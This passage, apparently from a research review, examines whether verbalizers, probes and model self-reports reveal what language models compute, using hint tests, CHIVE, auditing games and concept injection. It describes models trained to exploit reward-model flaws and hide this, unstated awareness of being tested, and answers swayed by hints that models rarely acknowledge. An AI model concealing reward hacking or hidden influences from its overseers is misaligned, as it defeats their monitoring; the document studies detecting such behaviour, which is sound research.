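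Since the rivals are edited copies, a monitor can sometimes spot the original without any evidence. Denamganaï estimated how often by giving the monitor a description from a different conversation. If the AUROC is A with the right description and A₀ with the wrong one, the gain is

(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the distance to a perfect score that the evidence covers. With descriptions from Qwen2.5-7B's NLA, A was 0.615 and A₀ was 0.563, a gain of 12%. The transcript gave 99.7%.

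| What the monitor read | Gain with the original wording | Gain with the true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript (Qwen conversations) | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| NLA description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA description, Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 25% |

The descriptions were much better at conveying the general subject. When the rival accounts accurately described other conversations, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions.

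The comparison with the transcript is a bit unfair to the NLA. It sets a description of one activation against the entire conversation, and a judge that read the transcript had already removed any rival accounts it found acceptable. Some of the detail may also have been hard to extract from that activation by any method. A linear probe trained to predict the conversation's overall content gained 17% with the original wording, but had no statistically significant gain once the true account was paraphrased. An activation oracle for Gemma gained 19%, but Denamganaï prompted it only with "Describe this text", which is not how its developers trained it to work.

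These accounts concern facts that a reader could determine from the transcript without an NLA. Denamganaï's other experiment concerns a fact about the model's processing, where a verbalizer could be more useful. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and each prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The hint had changed the answer in half the cases, and in the other half it pointed to the answer that the model gave without any hint. Both kinds of transcript look the same because each shows a hint that names a letter and then the model answering with that letter.

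A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly tell the cases apart. Its AUROC on two sets of questions was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the 465 NLA descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No monitor that read them gained more than 8%.

The probe may have scored well partly by detecting whether the hint was correct, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while hints that didn't change it usually pointed to the right one. A monitor with the correct answers but no information about the model could reach 0.82 on one question set. This shortcut doesn't work on the questions from that set that Qwen got wrong without a hint, and the probe still reached 0.84 on those, although the small number of cases leaves an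 uncertainty range of 0.67 to 0.96. So the activation probably did contain information about the hint's effect. The probe had an advantage over the NLA, though, because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact distinction, whereas the NLA had a few sentences to describe whatever would best help reconstruct the activation.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Tests with planted hints are narrow, and many real behaviours have causes that nobody planted. CHIVE, the method Karvonen and colleagues used to compare interpretability tools, finds such behaviours in ordinary conversations. It works in four steps.

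1. The target model answers thousands of real prompts, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause, and the target model answers each edited version another 30 times.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

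Karvonen and colleagues use the experiments to write claims instead of treating the explanation itself as correct. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, leaving out the uncertain cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each of those edits was worth trying. A separate model describes each edit without access to its result, so the wording can't reveal whether the claim is true.

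A predictor model then estimates the probability that each claim is true, using the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one tool. The tools are an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder whose features have short written labels. The table gives AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B for three predictor models.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
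| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls or more tokens per call made no difference, and neither did an overnight search for better prompts. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B.

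The predictors did use the tools. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it didn't, mostly towards predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% where it didn't, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

The most likely reason is that the descriptions mention the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The NLA outputs usually described both, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three claims (0.6%). Reading the descriptions at every token, not just the tokens the predictor chose, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised its AUROC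 by only 0.001, so the predictor could already get nearly all of that information from the text.

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, which is reasonable, since xQc is one. The predictor concluded from them that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA, it had leaned towards the correct prediction that changing the default would matter.

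The NLA has also helped predict Gemma's behavior. Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if reminded that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions showed no distinction between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly predicted that the reminder would have no effect.

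Karvonen and colleagues point out several limits of this test. Anyone who can edit the prompt and run the model can get the answer directly, so the test is only a proxy for harder cases where no such experiment is possible. The tools also couldn't intervene on the model. Nobody knows how high a score is achievable, because some effects may be impossible to predict without testing them.

### The evidence in favour

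The best results for verbalizers come from *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a secret or a hidden goal and others try to discover it. Anthropic tested its activation oracles on four such tasks, including the Taboo game described earlier. The oracles matched or beat the best previous method on three. On the fourth, prompting the model was enough to elicit the secret.

Li and colleagues' objection is weak here. Anthropic trained the oracles on the original model, before the fine-tuning that added the secret, so an oracle couldn't have learned the secret word in training. In the Taboo game, it also read the activation before the model had written any hints. The word must have come from the activations, unless it was a lucky guess.

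Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a harder game. Invented documents about an Oxford study had taught a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that *reward models*, which score answers during training, have 52 strange preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to hide this. An auditing agent succeeded if it found out that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws. With an NLA, agents could do this without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't help in either case. But the NLA didn't help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, where they often found the fake study almost at once. Nor did it significantly increase the number of strange behaviours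 that agents found. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

Tools that read a model's internals have done less well in other games. Denamganaï describes AuditBench, a set of 56 trained models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. On this set, tools that only converse with the model beat those that read its internals, including activation oracles.

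Case studies of ordinary models offer another kind of support. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the model had decided the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English whose replies were still in the original language. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Opus reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate method for tracing its computation supported this.

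Karvonen and colleagues question whether the NLA was necessary. They gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour in each of four such cases and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An investigator still has to find out which of the five guesses is right. A description that points to one of them could save time, but the NLA didn't help on CHIVE, which measures the ability to find the right cause.

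Editing the descriptions gives stronger evidence because it tests cause and effect. When Opus was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it tended to end the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the NLA's description at the end of the first line, changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, and rebuilt an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activation stopped it from using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This intervention worked about half the time.

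A second experiment is harder than the first to explain as just a push towards a word in the edited text. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Opus gave odd numbers more often, although nothing in the edit named an odd number. The behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't occur through Anthropic's public interface. A reader of the prompt might also have guessed that the reward was responsible. But the edit showed that changing the description of the reward changed the answer, which reading the transcript could not show.

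### Thoughts that the model doesn't write down

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use NLAs to detect when a model internally represents its situation as a test but doesn't mention one in its output. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply and looked for signs of this representation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed such signs, and in seven of those 10, the model's output didn't mention a test in any transcript. In real coding sessions, the rate was 4%.

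But many tests are recognisable from their text. One description flagged as showing awareness of being tested was "Consistent with swebench task format", which anyone familiar with that coding benchmark could have written from the prompt. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate of flagged descriptions, but it also changed the text. A more convincing check was to keep the prompts the same and add or subtract a direction in the activations associated with being tested. The rate rose when the direction was added and fell when it was subtracted, even on tests where the model's output didn't mention being tested. The NLA was therefore responding to the activations, although this doesn't show that the unaltered activations also encoded a suspicion of being tested.

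Intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out are easier to check. Denamganaï describes a benchmark by Blank and colleagues that asks, for example, for the chemical symbol of element 26. The model answers "Fe" without writing "iron", and the test is whether a verbalizer mentions iron. NLAs recovered much of this content, but nearly every description also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. A reader could also infer many of the hidden steps from the prompt, and a baseline that did so performed well. A verbalizer that recovered the question could work out "iron" in the same way. Anthropic raises this concern about its own oracles, which might combine clues and conclude that the user is Irish even though the target model never did.

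Better training might help, since Anthropic found that activation oracles improved with more data and more varied data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made oracles from their NLA verbalizers, and these did better than oracles given only the same question-and-answer training, but a simpler pretraining method often worked just as well. Rewording a question could also shift the scores by about 10%. Karvonen and colleagues trained extra oracles for Qwen3-8B on new synthetic data, but these did no better than Anthropic's.

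Another approach is to train on changes in behaviour. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how two models were affected when a user suggested that a story's narrator was in the wrong. They kept a reply fixed, ran it after the prompt with and without the suggestion, and compared the model's next-word probabilities at every point. Then they trained a small network to edit the activations under one prompt so that the probabilities matched those under the other. On a DeepSeek model, this closed 47.8% of the gap. A network trained to reproduce the activations closed 20.4%, and on a Gemma model it could widen the gap. At least in this setting, how closely a network matches activations is a poor guide to how closely it matches behaviour.

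The models rarely acknowledged the suggestion's influence. Im and colleagues found an explicit acknowledgement in at least 4 of 500 replies from Gemma and 113 of 500 from the DeepSeek model, though the suggestion cut the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%. The edits that mattered most were often at the words of the question and at filler such as spaces and punctuation, where a reader of the reply would have no reason to look. The network's success at matching outputs is a measure of fidelity, so by itself it doesn't show that the model works this way. The researchers therefore treated the network's edits as hypotheses, tested them on the original model's activations, and found that the question and filler tokens did carry a substantial part of the suggestion's influence.

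### Why verbalizers win auditing games and fail on ordinary behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues think the difference comes from what an auditor has to find. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a concept active in a model even when the prompt is unrelated to it. An auditor can succeed by listing the concepts in the descriptions and removing those already in the text. In the Taboo game, whatever remains is probably the secret word.

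That strategy fails on ordinary behaviour because the cause is usually already in the prompt. In the Twitch example, the prompt contained "xqc". The predictor needed to know that this default setting, not the streamer's fame, had produced the answer. Even an accurate list of active concepts doesn't contain that kind of fact. The activations may contain it and current verbalizers miss it, or it may only be recoverable by studying how the weights turn one activation into the next.

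The transcript is also a stronger baseline for an ordinary model. A predictor such as Opus can predict Gemma's behavior using its extensive knowledge of language models in general, but that knowledge doesn't cover a secret trained into one particular model.

Activation oracles can find a secret word, yet LIT scored close to zero on PersonaQA's shuffled attributes. The oracles' broader training may be part of the reason, but the tasks also differ. A model trained to play Taboo uses its word throughout the game, whereas a fact such as someone's favourite drink may not be active in a model until a question calls for it. If researchers record the activations before then, neither tool can describe the fact.

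The success with the Oxford study has another possible explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started that NLA as a copy of the trained model, so its verbalizer had also learned about the study. The verbalizer could have drawn the reward-model flaws from its own training rather than from the activations, as Li and colleagues' verbalizer did with the invented people. The auditor would still have reached the right answer, because the copy and the original had learned the same things. Running the same verbalizer on an ordinary model's activations would help separate the two explanations, since any mention of the study would have to come from the verbalizer.

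## Model self-reports as input, label and benchmark

The easiest way to get a description of a model's internal state is to ask the model for one. Researchers use the reply as an input, a label or a benchmark, and each use has its own flaw.

A tool may take the self-report as *input*, either as text or through activations recorded after the model has given it. Such a tool can score well by repeating what the model has already said.

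Researchers may also use self-reports as *training labels*, as the engineer did in the invented hint example. Errors in the labels usually limit how good the tool can be, but not if they are random in the right way. Suppose the 60 admissions were a random fifth of the 300 changed answers, and a probe that could detect changes read activations from before the self-report. The probe couldn't distinguish admitted changes from unadmitted ones, so it would learn to give 0.2 to every changed answer and 0 to all the others. Its AUROC for detecting changed answers would be 1, even though its labels missed four changes in five. Label errors do limit the probe if the omissions follow a pattern. For example, if a model admits to following a professor's opinion but never admits to using a leaked answer key, the probe may learn to detect only whether a professor is mentioned.

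The third use is as a benchmark, where researchers score a tool by how often it agrees with the self-report. High agreement could mean that both are right, that they share an error, or that one was trained to match the other. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), for example, researchers trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer was correct, then fine-tuned the model to state the probe's score as its confidence. This makes the stated confidence more useful, but its agreement with the probe no longer confirms either. Neither detects wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

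### Lessons from psychological testing

Psychologists call one of these problems *criterion contamination*. An employer might check whether an aptitude test works by comparing applicants' scores with their supervisors' later ratings, the *criterion*. If the supervisors have seen the scores, their ratings may reflect them, making a worthless test seem to predict performance. The same thing can happen when researchers compare a probe with a self-report, if the activations already contain the reply or the model's preparation for it.

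A test also needs *discriminant validity*, meaning that it shouldn't track other things as closely as the thing it is supposed to measure. An anxiety questionnaire that tracks depression just as well is a poor measure of anxiety, even if it tracks anxiety closely.

In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest argued that a test should also have *incremental validity*, meaning that it should improve on predictions from information that is already easy to get, such as an interview or a case history. A personality test might predict a diagnosis quite well and still add nothing to what a clinician already knows. Conditional probing applies the same standard to activations, and CHIVE applies it to verbalizers.

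### Asking a model how happy it is

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, examined models' numerical self-reports of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. For each state they built a probe from replies that the model wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. To check the probes, they pushed the activations along each probe's direction and had another model judge which of two replies better expressed the state. The judge chose the expected reply more often than chance for every model and state.

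After each turn, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, then removed the question and the rating before continuing. Earlier comparisons had read the probe only after such a question. They also read it before the question, over the model's previous reply, where it was only weakly related to the rating. Even where the association was positive and statistically significant, the probe accounted for an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% after the question. For three of the four states, the average rating rose over the conversation while the probe's score fell.

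Asking the question also shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same point after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far, so the mention of feelings wasn't the cause. Criterion contamination may explain part of the stronger association after the question, because the probe then reads the same computation that produces the rating. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe may be detecting the number the model is about to give.

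The ratings had poor discriminant validity. Each model had four probes, and a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Picking a probe at random would give 8 on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Similarity between the probes explained little of this. A finer test that used the size of the associations did find a slight preference for the right probe.

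The ratings weren't very specific to the model either. A model's rating of itself was associated with its rating of "the assistant" (the same model under another name) at 0.31 to 0.44, and almost as strongly with its rating of the user, at 0.27 to 0.38.

The ratings depend on something internal. When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the matching rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. But a rating can depend on a state and still measure it badly, because many other things also affect the rating. Larger models' ratings were no closer to the state before the question and no more specific to the right probe, though the largest model tested had only 27 billion parameters.

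The probes may measure the mood a reply expresses rather than any state behind it. Martorell and Bianchi answer that a self-report that doesn't match even the mood of the model's last reply is a poor measure. That seems right, but it leaves open whether both the probes and the self-reports miss some further state.

### Stated confidence

Confidence is easier to study than happiness, because researchers can check against an answer key whether a model that states 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three signals in five small Qwen2.5 models: the model's stated confidence, a probe on activations from before the answer, and the agreement among ten sampled answers.

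Stated confidence depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. When they asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. When they let the models pass, with a penalty for wrong answers, the models passed on 26.8% of those same questions. The correlation between the numeric ratings and ratings on a five-label scale was only 0.13.

The table compares the signals on the 842 questions that had all three. Stated confidence uses the five-label scale. Calibration error is the typical gap between a signal's probabilities and how often the answers were right. Resolution is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better.

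| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best calibration but the worst Brier score. Once calibrated, its values stay close to 28%, the share of answers that were right, so they do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

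Other studies also find that probes do better than stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this in three domains. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. But better calibration doesn't require more information. When that model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, it was right 44% of the time. Anyone with this record could replace 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 without a probe. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recalibrated several signals, after which the best probe had a Brier score of 0.184 and the best signal from the model's outputs had a score of 0.187.

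A probe has incremental validity only if it can distinguish between answers for which the model stated the same confidence. Conditional probing with stated confidence as the baseline would test this directly, but such a test seems to be missing from the literature.

*Not One Belief* (2026) describes two results from other researchers that give some reason to expect a probe to add information beyond a model's stated confidence. Kumaran found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer than of whether the answer was right. Miao and Ungar found that the direction of an accuracy probe is nearly at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence. Two such directions can still give correlated scores, so the second result doesn't show how much a probe would add.

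The closest tests use baselines other than the model's stated confidence. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measures how much activations improve on predictions made from an answer's length and the probabilities of its words. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to comparisons across questions once the baseline included the question's difficulty, but they still helped to tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe's predictions of correctness were at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than predictions from features of the prompt. So a good baseline for a confidence probe should probably include information about the question as well as the model's stated confidence.

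### Predicting one's own behaviour

A self-report can also carry privileged information itself, if an outsider with the same text could not have given it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a model that correctly inferred its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They count this as a minimal form of introspection. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites a later experiment by Song and others in which a different model inferred the temperature just as accurately from the same prompt and text.

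In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared how well a model predicts its own replies with how well another model predicts them. For example, they asked for the second character of a model's reply to "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would reply "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on such facts about itself, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o reached 49.4% and Llama 36.6%.

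Since the advantage appeared in both directions, greater general ability can't explain it. More training data didn't help the outsider much, and its accuracy levelled off at 35.2%. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any new questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%, which would be surprising if it had only memorised facts about itself.

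The design doesn't rule out that any sufficiently similar model would do as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection and test it on 21 open models. They measured which of two sentences or words a model assigns the higher probability, then asked the model which was better. If models introspect, a model's replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model, such as one that differs only in its random starting weights. In general, the more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, with no further advantage when the replies and probabilities came from the same model.

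This result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before training. Song and colleagues did no training, and when two models are nearly identical, neither can have much advantage in predicting itself. Together the papers suggest that self-prediction has to be taught, but they leave open how much of a trained model's advantage a nearly identical model would share. However, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models without special training, using a benchmark designed to rule out inference from outside the model.

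Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers, with discouraging results. In the example they report, Llama predicted its own behaviour less accurately (74.5%) than GPT-4o did (76.5%).

### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further and trained models to describe internal features and predict the results of experiments on a model. The explainer was either a fine-tuned copy of the model under study or a different model. The table shows how well explainers described the internals of Llama-3.1-8B. The score is the correlation between actual activity and the activity predicted from the description, multiplied by 100.

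| Explainer | Single features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations first translated into its own format | 45.2 | 33.8 |

The model explains itself much better than an unrelated model does, but its earlier version does about equally well. The larger Llama also improves a lot after training on how to translate the smaller one's activations. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from being able to read the activations' format, which a closely related model can also do. Li, Guo and colleagues report that similar models make better explainers, and they count this as a form of privileged access. Which description is right may not matter to an engineer who wants an explainer that takes few resources, but the result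 isn't evidence of information available only to the model itself.

The explainers learned to describe single features from automatically written descriptions, which scored only 43.3. The trained model scored slightly higher, so errors in the descriptions did not limit it to the descriptions' own score, presumably because many of those errors were random.

The second task was to predict how replacing an activation would change an answer. Llama and Qwen each predicted their own results better than the other model did. The third task was to predict whether removing a hint would change an answer, and to what.

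| Model that answered | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2% | 33.1% |

Li, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. They still see evidence of privileged access, because each model explained its own behaviour better than the other model's. But that comparison can't rule out that Qwen did better on itself just because its answers are easier to predict. An overseer wants the best explainer for a particular model, which for Llama was Qwen.

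### Injected concepts

Concept injection is a more direct test. Researchers add the direction for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations without changing the prompt, then ask whether the model notices an injected thought. The answer can't be inferred from the prompt alone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

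One simpler explanation is that injection makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post that repeats the experiment on 14 open models, objects that models favour "no" so strongly on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" that even a large push towards "yes" wouldn't change the answer. The post instead compares the models' underlying scores for "yes" and "no". On average, injection moved these scores about equally for questions about injected thoughts and for factual questions, though individual models differed strongly in both directions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also attributes the effect in small models to a general bias towards "yes".

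A model may also name the injected concept without having detected anything, because an injection that is still active while the model answers makes the concept's name a likely next word. The blog post tests for knowledge of the concept by asking about one concept while injecting another. For example, a model might have to answer whether it detects a thought about oceans when the injected concept is masquerades. If it could identify the injection, its answer should move further towards "yes" when the two concepts match. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference between matched and mismatched concepts.

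This is good evidence that these models didn't identify the concept, but they may still have detected that something had happened. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue for this combination in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Their models detected injections but guessed at the content, and "apple" was the most common wrong guess. The post didn't test the Claude models either.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) switch the injection off before they question the model, so that it can't directly make the model name the concept. They alter Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's activations only while it processes the first part of a conversation, whose text is fixed. With a document explaining how introspection might work, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Without the document, it was 0.3% and 0.2%. Readings from a late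 layer also gave up to 1.66 bits of information, out of a possible 3.17, about which of nine concepts was injected. The model always missed cats and bread, but it identified programming 99.9% of the time.

So information about the concept does reach later processing by an internal route. The evidence that the model detects the injection is weaker, because injection also shifted its answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In some conditions, those answers shifted more than the answers to questions about injection. The model also did about equally well when the prompt wrongly stated that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights, so it apparently couldn't identify what kind of change they had made.

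In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) test that last point. In the original design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, which is another case of aliasing. They therefore added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish prompt effects from injections. The models' reports seem to track something unusual in general. That could still be useful to an overseer, but it is a much weaker ability than reading one's own thoughts.

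Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words, before any processing by the model's layers, matched or outperformed the models. The models in those studies may therefore have predicted the labels from the text alone. The injection studies rule out that explanation, so they are better evidence for privileged information.

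### When the probe and the self-report disagree

In injection experiments, the researchers know what they changed, so they can check a model's reports against it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used such an experiment to compare a probe with a model's own reports. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and altered its activations on one of them. They then tested whether a linear probe and the model itself could identify the altered sentence. Early in training, the probe was right in 98.3% of trials and the model in 11.1%, which is chance level. In the finished base model, the probe was right in 99.1% and the model in 89.6%.

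At the early stage, then, a disagreement almost always meant that the self-report was wrong. But the probe's success didn't show that the model had detected anything, because the same kind of probe was right in 37.2% of trials on an untrained network with random weights. The model's own score depended heavily on the details of the test. When the researchers made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

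Without an answer key, counting how often a tool disagrees with the self-report doesn't show how accurate the tool is. The hypothetical tool that flags the 60 admitted changes and 250 other runs disagrees with the self-report in those 250 runs and is right in 180 of them. A tool that was right in only 20 of its 250 extra flags would also agree with the self-report in 75% of all runs. Only a rerun without the hint would distinguish the two tools.

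Researchers could test both sources on cases with known answers and trust the more accurate one elsewhere. This works only if the other cases are similar, and a model that conceals something is likely to differ from the models that supplied the known cases. Researchers could also look for a third measure, as Martorell and Bianchi did when they showed that pushing activations along the wellbeing probe made replies sound happier. That result supports the probe as a measure of how happy a reply sounds. But when the probe's score falls and the model's rating of its own happiness rises, the result doesn't settle which one is right about the model, because there is no agreed test for whether a model is happy.

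## Experiments that isolate what the internals add

Researchers can check whether a model answered a question correctly or whether a hint changed its answer, but no one can check how happy it is. For properties that can be checked, the cleanest experiments keep the visible text the same and vary only which internal computations a tool can read.

### Probes on a model's own activations and on another model's

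Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, gave the same questions to three models of similar size: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the question and trained probes to predict whether a given model, such as Qwen, would answer correctly. One probe was trained on Qwen's own activations, and the others on Llama's or Gemma's. If Qwen's activations contain information about whether Qwen will answer correctly that another model can't get from the question, the first probe should do best.

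Another model's activations predicted a model's correctness about as well as the model's own activations did, for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. Gemma's own activations had a small lead on factual questions, but they were usually also the best predictor of the other models' correctness, so Gemma may simply represent questions in a more useful way.

Much of the probes' performance seems to have come from the topic of each question. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a sentence beginning "This text discusses", and trained new probes on the activations from that sentence. The new probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on three factual datasets, and 76% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, they did no better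 than chance.

### Scoring only the disagreements

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage for probes that read a model's own internals. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detects whether Llama will succeed is also a decent predictor of whether Qwen will. They scored the probes again using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Own-model probes led by about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but had no lead on mathematical ones.

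That 5% is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, the same kind of measure as Denamganaï's gain. In AUROC, the leads were small. When the researchers added a fourth, larger model, 11 of the 12 factual combinations had leads of 0.015 to 0.034, and the other had no lead. Together with the percentages, these differences imply that the own-model probes scored only around 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, not much better than guessing.

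The researchers trained the probes on all the questions and singled out the disagreements only for testing. To see why, suppose Qwen and Llama each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a probe perfectly predicts whether Llama will be right. Both models are right on 400 questions, both are wrong on 400, and each is right alone on 100.

- Over all 1,000 questions, its AUROC for Qwen's correctness is 0.80.
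- On the 200 disagreements, Llama is right exactly when Qwen is wrong, so its AUROC is 0.
- If researchers trained it on the disagreements, it would learn to reverse its signal and score 1, with no information specific to Qwen.

Testing on the disagreements has a drawback too. In this example, a probe that guessed at random would beat the Llama probe by 0.5 on the disagreements, although the Llama probe is far more useful overall. Whether two models disagree depends on both models' answers, so selecting the disagreements creates an association between those answers, as with the refusals in the earlier collider example. A probe on a model's own activations can lead because those activations contain information or because the other probe's signal points the wrong way. Either explanation requires some model's activations to contain information about that model's own success, so the lead is evidence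 that privileged information exists, but it doesn't measure how much an overseer would gain from it. On the full set of questions, the gain was close to zero.

Ashuach and colleagues consider the objection that disagreements are just harder questions. They reply that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the other-model probes declined more. But the reversal would also produce that pattern. A more direct test would use every question and compare a probe trained on both models' activations with one trained only on the other model's.

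The probes read activations from before the models began writing, so they would have missed any signal that formed while a model worked through a problem. This particularly limits the result for mathematics, where the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working before answering, compared with 32 tokens for a factual question.

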